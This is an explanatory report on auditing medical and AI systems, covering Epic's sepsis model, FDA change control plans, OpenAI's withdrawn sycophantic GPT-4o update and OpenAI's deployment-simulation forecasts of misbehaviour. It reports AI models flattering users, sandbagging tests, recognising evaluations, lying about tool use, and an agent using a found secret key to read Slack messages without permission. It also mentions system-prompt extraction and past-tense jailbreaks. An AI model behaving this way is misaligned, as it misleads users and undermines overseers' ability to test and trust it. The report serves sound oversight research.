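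Timing accounts for part of the gap. One of the model's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at noon. An evaluation that includes every score before noon will count the 10:15 score as an early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan (2024) reported on a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model looked accurate mainly when the evaluation included predictions made after doctors had begun tests or treatment.

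The other main disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes to define it, and these vary between hospitals. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" on its own definition, but called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

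Epic objected to the different definition. It also complained that the researchers had ignored two published studies and had not calibrated the model for their own patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The calibration complaint is only partly convincing, because a new threshold would have changed how many cases the model caught but not how it ranked patients, which is what the 63% measures. The hip fracture software that failed at Stanford, by contrast, still ranked the new X-rays well and needed only a new threshold.

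Outside tests of the original model produced figures from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so at some hospitals, unlike at Michigan, it worked about as well as Epic had said.

An FDA review might not have caught the problem, because reviewers who accepted Epic's definition and the timing of its tests would have seen good results. Each hospital could have learned more by running the model without showing staff the scores and checking how many cases it identified before doctors did. Such a test puts no patient at risk from a bad alert.

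### What Epic changed

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It was a different type of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The original had fixed settings, but each hospital trains the new one on its own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The changes addressed several of the published criticisms, which suggests that the outside audits influenced Epic, although it might have updated the four-year-old model anyway.

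Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The original scored between 65% and 84% on the same ranking measure, and the new one between 82% and 92%. The new version was better at every site, but when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

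Many patients did not benefit from the correction for years. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. The University of Michigan used the original for alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their audit.

Nobody has shown how many patients the original model harmed. Doctors often recognised sepsis without it, so patients it missed may still have been treated. The more likely harms were wasted time, staff who learned to ignore alerts, and perhaps false reassurance when no alert came. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

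### How a developer gets future changes approved in advance

If Epic's model had been an FDA-cleared device, replacing it would probably have required a new submission. The FDA generally requires one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which slows developers who want to retrain their software often. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its August 2025 edition both list three parts for the plan: a description of the changes, the methods for testing them and an assessment of their effects.

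To sell the hip fracture software across the United States and set a new threshold at each hospital, its makers would follow this process.

1. The developer describes the change. It says which setting will change and why, how often, whether a person or the software will make the change, and whether it will differ between hospitals.
2. It writes the test that each change must pass. For instance, the software might have to find at least 95% of fractures and clear at least 85% of healthy hips, on X-rays from the new hospital that nobody used to choose the threshold. The developer also explains how it will collect the data, carry out any retraining and inform users.
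3. It assesses the likely effects. A lower threshold should catch more fractures but will also cause more false alarms, so the developer has to say how it will limit that harm.
4. FDA staff review the plan together with the device. They can ask for revisions, or authorise the device without the plan.
5. At each hospital, the developer runs the test. If the software passes, the developer can make the change without asking the FDA again, but has to record it and update the instructions as the plan requires. If the software fails, the developer can't use the plan to release that change.

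A developer that ignores its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. The required records resemble the design history files that Raji and colleagues wanted for AI in general.

### How well these plans suit software that keeps changing

The plans remove much of the conflict between careful review and fast development, because the slow review happens only once. They also make it harder for a developer to lower its standards when an update performs worse than hoped, because the developer set the pass mark before seeing the result.

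A poor update can pass its test by luck, especially if the test is small or the developer makes several attempts. Suppose the plan requires an update to find 95% of fractures, but the update finds only 90% on average. On a test with 40 fractures, it has about a 22% chance of passing. If the developer tries five equally poor versions, each on a new sample of 40 fractures, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. On a test with 200 fractures, a single poor version would pass less than 1% of the time. FDA staff therefore need to check the size of the test and the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

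The FDA also relies on the developer to run these tests honestly. It does not intend to re-examine the adequacy of changes that followed an approved plan, even when the developer later submits the device for another review. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, until the FDA has reviewed a later version. This rule limits the damage if a series of changes goes wrong.

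A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific, testable changes, and these must keep the device within its intended use. Training Epic's second version on each hospital's patients could fit such a plan. Replacing the first version with a different type of model and a new definition of sepsis would be much harder to specify in advance, and no plan could have made hospitals install the replacement.

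Changes at a hospital, such as a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new treatment routine, can also make software less accurate, even if the developer hasn't changed it. The FDA asks for plans to monitor performance in real use "as applicable", so a plan could include little monitoring. A change control plan is a good way to review planned updates, but it needs to be combined with continuous audits.

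### The FDA's rules in 2026 and the limits of surveillance

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to use, has been a draft since January 2025. According to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency now aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance is mostly recommendations, though the laws it explains are binding.

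Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a single score, may need a different approach. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the US market yet used it in a regulated way. On August 18 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not guidance and that its 26 questions include whether to test a device's competence before sale and how to treat AI agents. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

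The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could make sense for faults that appear only in real use, if the monitoring finds them quickly.

Present surveillance is a weak basis for that trade. Manufacturers must report certain problems to an FDA database, and doctors can report them voluntarily. Ren and colleagues searched this database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that companies had recalled. They matched reports by company and device name, so they may have missed some, and companies may have found other faults through their own checks. But doctors may never learn that software has overlooked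 a tumour, so they are less likely to report it than a broken scanner.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse after a set time unless the company supplies data confirming that its device works. The company would then have to look for this evidence itself rather than wait for others to report problems.

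## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

No regulator had to approve the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, on Friday 25 April and had begun withdrawing it by Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. One user jokingly proposed a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

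OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, each combining many smaller changes. This is agile development, in which a team builds software in short, repeated cycles instead of fixing a full specification in advance. Raji and colleagues argued in 2020 that agile development makes AI systems hard to audit. The April update is a useful test of their argument because OpenAI explained how it had checked the model and why the checks failed.

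### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which engineers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

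It then put the new model through several checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged its manner | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
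| A/B test | A small number of users tried the model | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test, which compared the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users who still had the old one, was particularly misleading. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But people often like flattery, so a model can do well on this test because it is sycophantic. OpenAI had also used ratings from users to train the model, so the test had the same bias as the training. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without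 showing that the approval was a bad sign.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

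These checks were not an audit. The Model Behavior team helped shape the product it was judging, and no test measured whether the new model followed the Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy.

### The launch and the withdrawal

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good measurements and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and users started complaining as soon as they had the new version. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

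Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. The earlier prompt supposedly told the model to "match the user's vibe". If the extracted prompt is genuine, a few lines of text may have contributed to the fault, and an audit of the trained model without its prompt could have missed their effect.

The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the withdrawal had solved the problem.

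OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement. Some users could volunteer to try models early. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

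These changes fit the mistakes well, but OpenAI's own managers still decide whether to launch. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers still had a strong reason to favour a model that people liked, though this does not show that OpenAI broke its promises.

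### How fast development makes audits harder

Raji and colleagues contrast agile development with the older "waterfall" approach, in which a team writes down the requirements, builds the product and then tests it against them. An auditor can then ask for the test result for each requirement. AI developers may never write the requirements down, in which case the auditor has nothing to check the product against.

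OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but this written requirement had no test or pass mark. For example, engineers could have asked the model to assess 500 plainly bad business plans and blocked the launch if it praised more than 2% of them. Software could run such a test in hours, so a short development cycle is a poor reason for not having one. It is harder to decide when encouragement becomes flattery. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that fairness has some agreed standards, such as the four-fifths rule, while much work on AI safety still assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

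A better explanation for the fault is that changing one part of a learned system can change all the others. Raji and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "Change Anything Change Everything". In ordinary software, a programmer who edits the invoice page can be fairly confident that the login page still works. A language model has no separate part for honesty or politeness, so training that improves one can damage the other.

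OpenAI had tested many changes separately before combining them. It initially believed that changes that looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6. Engineers add three new signals, each with 10% of the total weight, and each gives the frank answer 4 points and the flattering one 9. With only one new signal added, the frank answer still wins by 7.6 points to 6.3, but with all three the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8.

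- With one new signal, the frank answer scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, and the flattering answer scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3.
- With all three, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and the flattering answer scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9.

Training favours the frank answer if engineers add any one or two of these signals, but favours flattery if they add all three. Engineers who test each signal alone will find nothing wrong, so they have to test the final combination for every behaviour that matters. OpenAI tested the final combination, but not for sycophancy.

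Another difficulty is that developers soon replace the version auditors examined. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit over 13 months. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Each study kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used to reach it. The fourth kept its name, but its bias towards founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

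Founders from elite universities received more money in every run, including runs with the replacement models, so the first audit correctly detected a bias that many models share. But its estimate of the size of that bias was no longer right for any model on sale. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while the providers Facchini studied promise only zero to six months' notice of a change. In the two cases Facchini could check, the providers did not keep that promise.

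An audit can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A developer may edit the system prompt, relax a filter or let the model use a new tool, and any of these can change how the model behaves. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit was meant to change its model's behavior. Outside testers may have a further problem, because they often work on unfinished models. OpenAI has described giving them early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. The predetermined change control plans used for medical devices would be little help with a change like "a better personality", because they cover narrow changes that a developer can specify in advance.

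Competition can also leave less time for tests. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine a later model, o3 (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

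Lack of time may not have caused the failure of the GPT-4o update. Testers had warned OpenAI before the launch, and more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced more good scores. Competition may have done more damage by affecting what the company measured. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

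### When a quick fix is enough

A company that can release an update in a day can also withdraw one that quickly, an advantage of agile development that the 2020 argument leaves out. Under the exposure formula, halving the time to a fix halves the harm.

OpenAI's accounts do not include an estimate of how often the April model did harm, so this example uses an invented rate of 10,000 cases of harmful encouragement a day. At that rate, there would have been 50,000 cases in the roughly five days between the start of the rollout and the end of the withdrawal. OpenAI had been releasing a major update about every ten weeks. If it had left the fault in place until the next one, there would have been 700,000 cases, so the withdrawal would have prevented about 93% of them.

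That calculation assumes that the restored version was harmless. A quick return to an earlier version prevents much less harm if that version has a milder form of the same fault. For example, if the restored version gave harmful encouragement half as often as the April model, it would have added 325,000 cases over the remaining 65 days, and the withdrawal would have prevented only about 46% of the harm.

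A quick response also helps only if somebody notices the fault. The flattery was easy to notice because users saw it in ordinary conversations and mocked it publicly. A person slowly losing touch with reality may enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them, and so have no reason to complain or press the thumbs-down button.

OpenAI was much slower to deal with this kind of harm. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The journalists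 do not attribute these cases specifically to the withdrawn update, and the earlier version had similar faults. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that was less validating and pushed back against delusions. This was about five months after the emails, whereas OpenAI had begun withdrawing the April update three days after launching it.

Ordinary trials are also too small to find such cases reliably. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and even a disastrous effect on all seven would hardly change the average rating. OpenAI had earlier worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of how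 ChatGPT affected the emotional well-being of 981 people. At the same rate, that study would have included fewer than one such person on average.

Some harms are also irreversible, even if the company releases a better model the next day. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including an allegation that the company's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old. A developer also cannot update or withdraw a stolen model. To prevent such harms, a company needs checks before launch or monitoring that picks up early signs. For a vulnerable user, that means noticing the first delusional conversation, before a hospital admission.

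### Audits that expire and start again

If a system changes every few weeks, an auditor can either repeat the whole audit each time or check which conclusions still hold. Brundage and colleagues take the second approach by proposing findings that expire. Each certificate would list the model version, the safety settings, how people access the system, and which changes are large enough to suspend the certificate.

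Suppose an auditor had certified an earlier version of GPT-4o as praising bad ideas in fewer than 2% of test conversations, on the condition that the training signals and system prompt stayed the same. Adding the thumbs-up signal would have suspended the certificate, and the auditor would have repeated the test on the new model. If the new model had praised bad ideas in 10% of the conversations, the auditor would not have renewed the certificate. This would have stopped the launch only if a law, a contract or the company's own rules required a valid certificate.

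Deciding which changes should trigger a review is difficult. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so a rule that covered only changes the company considered major might have missed it, but reviewing every change would overwhelm the auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require recertification. It may be better to start a review whenever automated tests show that the model's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount, whatever the company thinks of the update.

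They also want auditors to state how much confidence an audit deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they may still miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, with early pilots complete |
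| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Test logs, safety documents, staff interviews and a partial view inside the system | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
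| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. With a major update to ChatGPT every ten weeks, a six-month AAL-2 audit would begin with one version and end two or three versions later. This is why AAL-2 includes some continuous monitoring, with checks that the model being audited is the one the public is using. Findings about things that change more slowly, such as who can block a launch, would stay valid longer. An auditor who asked OpenAI what happens when expert testers disagree with an A/B test might have found the weakness months before the update.

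### Statistical monitoring after release

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical problem. Auditors choose a measurable property, set a limit for it, and keep estimating the risk that the deployed system exceeds that limit. If the risk becomes too high, the developer has to act, and the result guides the next update.

For example, suppose the limit is that ChatGPT may praise a clearly bad idea in 2% of relevant conversations, and reviewers check 1,000 of these a day. At the limit, they would expect about 20 cases a day. If an update raised the rate to 5%, they would see about 50 and notice on the first day. If it raised the rate to only 2.2%, they would need to check about 31,000 conversations, about a month of reviews, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Monitoring can therefore catch a sudden failure like the one in April quickly, but it takes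 much longer to catch a gradual drift.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the reviewers raise an alarm whenever a day's result would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the chatbot stayed exactly at the limit, they would still have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Some statistical methods control the total risk of a false alarm however often someone checks, but they usually require more data.

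In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) applies one of these methods to software updates. Software gives the old and new models the same inputs and records how often their answers differ. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the update cannot have changed the number of errors there. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the new model's accuracy can be at most one percentage point lower, and this holds even if nobody knows the correct answers. If they disagree more often, people check only a sample of the disagreements.

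Balachandran tried the method on more than 14,000 replayed streams of data. It approved 56% of harmless updates without human checking. When people had to check answers, they typically checked 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary random sampling. This could make it practical to audit every update to a system that sorts applications or reads X-rays. But the guarantee does not cover judgements about the quality of a chatbot's conversation, so the method could not have certified that the April model was free of flattery. Two versions of ChatGPT will rarely word an answer identically, so they would disagree on almost every input and the method would save no work.

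Most of the other proposals have less evidence behind them. The paper by Vadlamani and colleagues is a position paper that illustrates its approach with fairness rather than safety. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica and the developer disagreed about whether it was biased because they defined fairness differently, and continuous monitoring would not have settled that dispute. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that would record how long each conclusion about a system remains valid, and presents the benefit of its monitoring scheme as a hypothesis. When Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of frontier AI, its pilot audits were still plans (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*).

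Developers have gone further with their own monitoring. By November 2025, OpenAI was searching ChatGPT conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents if their child indicated plans for self-harm. To estimate how many such conversations the search misses, an outside auditor would need access to a sample of unflagged private chats.

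## OpenAI's forecasts of how its models would misbehave after release

The conversations OpenAI monitors after one release can also help it test the next model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each one would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened in use. When the rate of a fault changed substantially, their method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. But overall the forecasts were no better than assuming rates would stay the same, and one fault was 21 times as common as predicted.

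### Why test results differ from behaviour in use

Bad forecasts are a general problem with pre-release tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the real world, and gives three causes.

- A benchmark may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Models can answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, and in experiments some have underperformed during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.
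- Good scores may not carry over to real users. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.
- Testers can't think of every failure. Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the user rephrases it in the past tense.

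OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are real conversations where earlier models gave bad answers. These tests show whether a new model handles known difficult cases better, but not how often ordinary users will encounter a fault.

### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying information.
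2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Software searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply for every fault on the list. The share of replies with a fault becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze it along with the grader's instructions.
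5. If the company releases the model, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations with it.

For example, suppose a user asked the earlier model to look up a train time, the search failed, and the model said so. The new model receives the same conversation up to the failed search and may invent a time instead. If it invents search results in 20 of 10,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 200 cases per 100,000 replies.

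The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 were harmful content such as harassment and nine were deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the main results cover the last three releases. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. The study left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not apply to them.

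### What the forecasts got right

When a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. The challenging prompts cover nine of the 20 faults. On those nine, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

Much of that difference comes from one category, extremism. The challenging prompts never drew extremist content from any of the models, so the forecast based on them was "no change" all three times, and each counts as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a gap that could easily be chance. The simulation got all three extremism cases right, but it found only one or two examples per 100,000 replies, so luck may have helped with those as well.

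The forecast rates were often close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be forecast to occur about 7 or 15 times.

Williams and colleagues also found that their search for unlisted faults would have caught one fault in GPT-5.1 before release, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers already knew about the fault when they checked, and it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer faults.

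### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest alternative to a simulation is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. To compare the two approaches, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *r* is the measured rate. The penalty is lowest when the two are equal, and it rises as the measured rate becomes less probable under the forecast. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 faults. The last column gives the reduction in penalty from using the simulation instead of assuming no change, multiplied by 100,000. A negative number means the simulation did worse.

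| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 97 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 10 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | −3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −57 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −100 |

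The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its losses on the others outweighed its gains. A few common faults dominate this total. The simulation would have done better overall if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so for only 3 of the other 9, whose rates changed less, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. This favours the method, because a company mostly needs warning of large changes. Before release, however, nobody knows which faults will change that much, and a forecast of a large change could be an error in the simulation.

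OpenAI's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. OpenAI also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but it became about two and a half times as common. That error is worrying because emotional reliance is one of the categories closest to flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Flattery itself is not among the 20 categories.

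The forecasts in the table also date from after GPT-5.4's release. The team had registered an earlier set before release, which did slightly worse on average than assuming no change. That set did better than the challenging prompts, but chance would produce a lead that large about 13% of the time. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better. The final results are therefore a reasonable test of the improved method, but they don't show what OpenAI could have known on the day of release.

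OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63. OpenAI wrote that it would have investigated further if the most important categories had deteriorated more substantially, but it did not say what rate would count as substantial.

### Why the errors arose

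The simulation can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until people had used GPT-5.4 and then had the model replay its own users' conversations. This removed the difference in conversations, so any remaining difference from the measured rates came from the environment. They also measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

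The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to fix, because a web search may return different pages a month later.

Using older conversations caused smaller errors, and sometimes the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so fixing only one could make a particular forecast worse. More recent conversations might help, since the rate of a typical fault varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

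These comparisons can't reveal mistakes by the grader, because the same grader checks the replies before and after release. If it misses half the cases both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make a test almost worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, but never when it recognises a test. Testers will see 95 cases per 100,000 tests if the model recognises 5% of them, but only one if it recognises 99%.

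*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which this awareness rose from 2% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a later one.

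Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations mostly lack these clues because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

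A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in traditional alignment tests, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

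### Simulating agents that use tools

AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times during one task, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Researchers can't safely run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They then showed an AI judge a real and a simulated record of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected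 from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

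The comparison favours Astra, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI considers the AI judge's verdicts more informative, and the judge mistook Astra's simulated records for real ones 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

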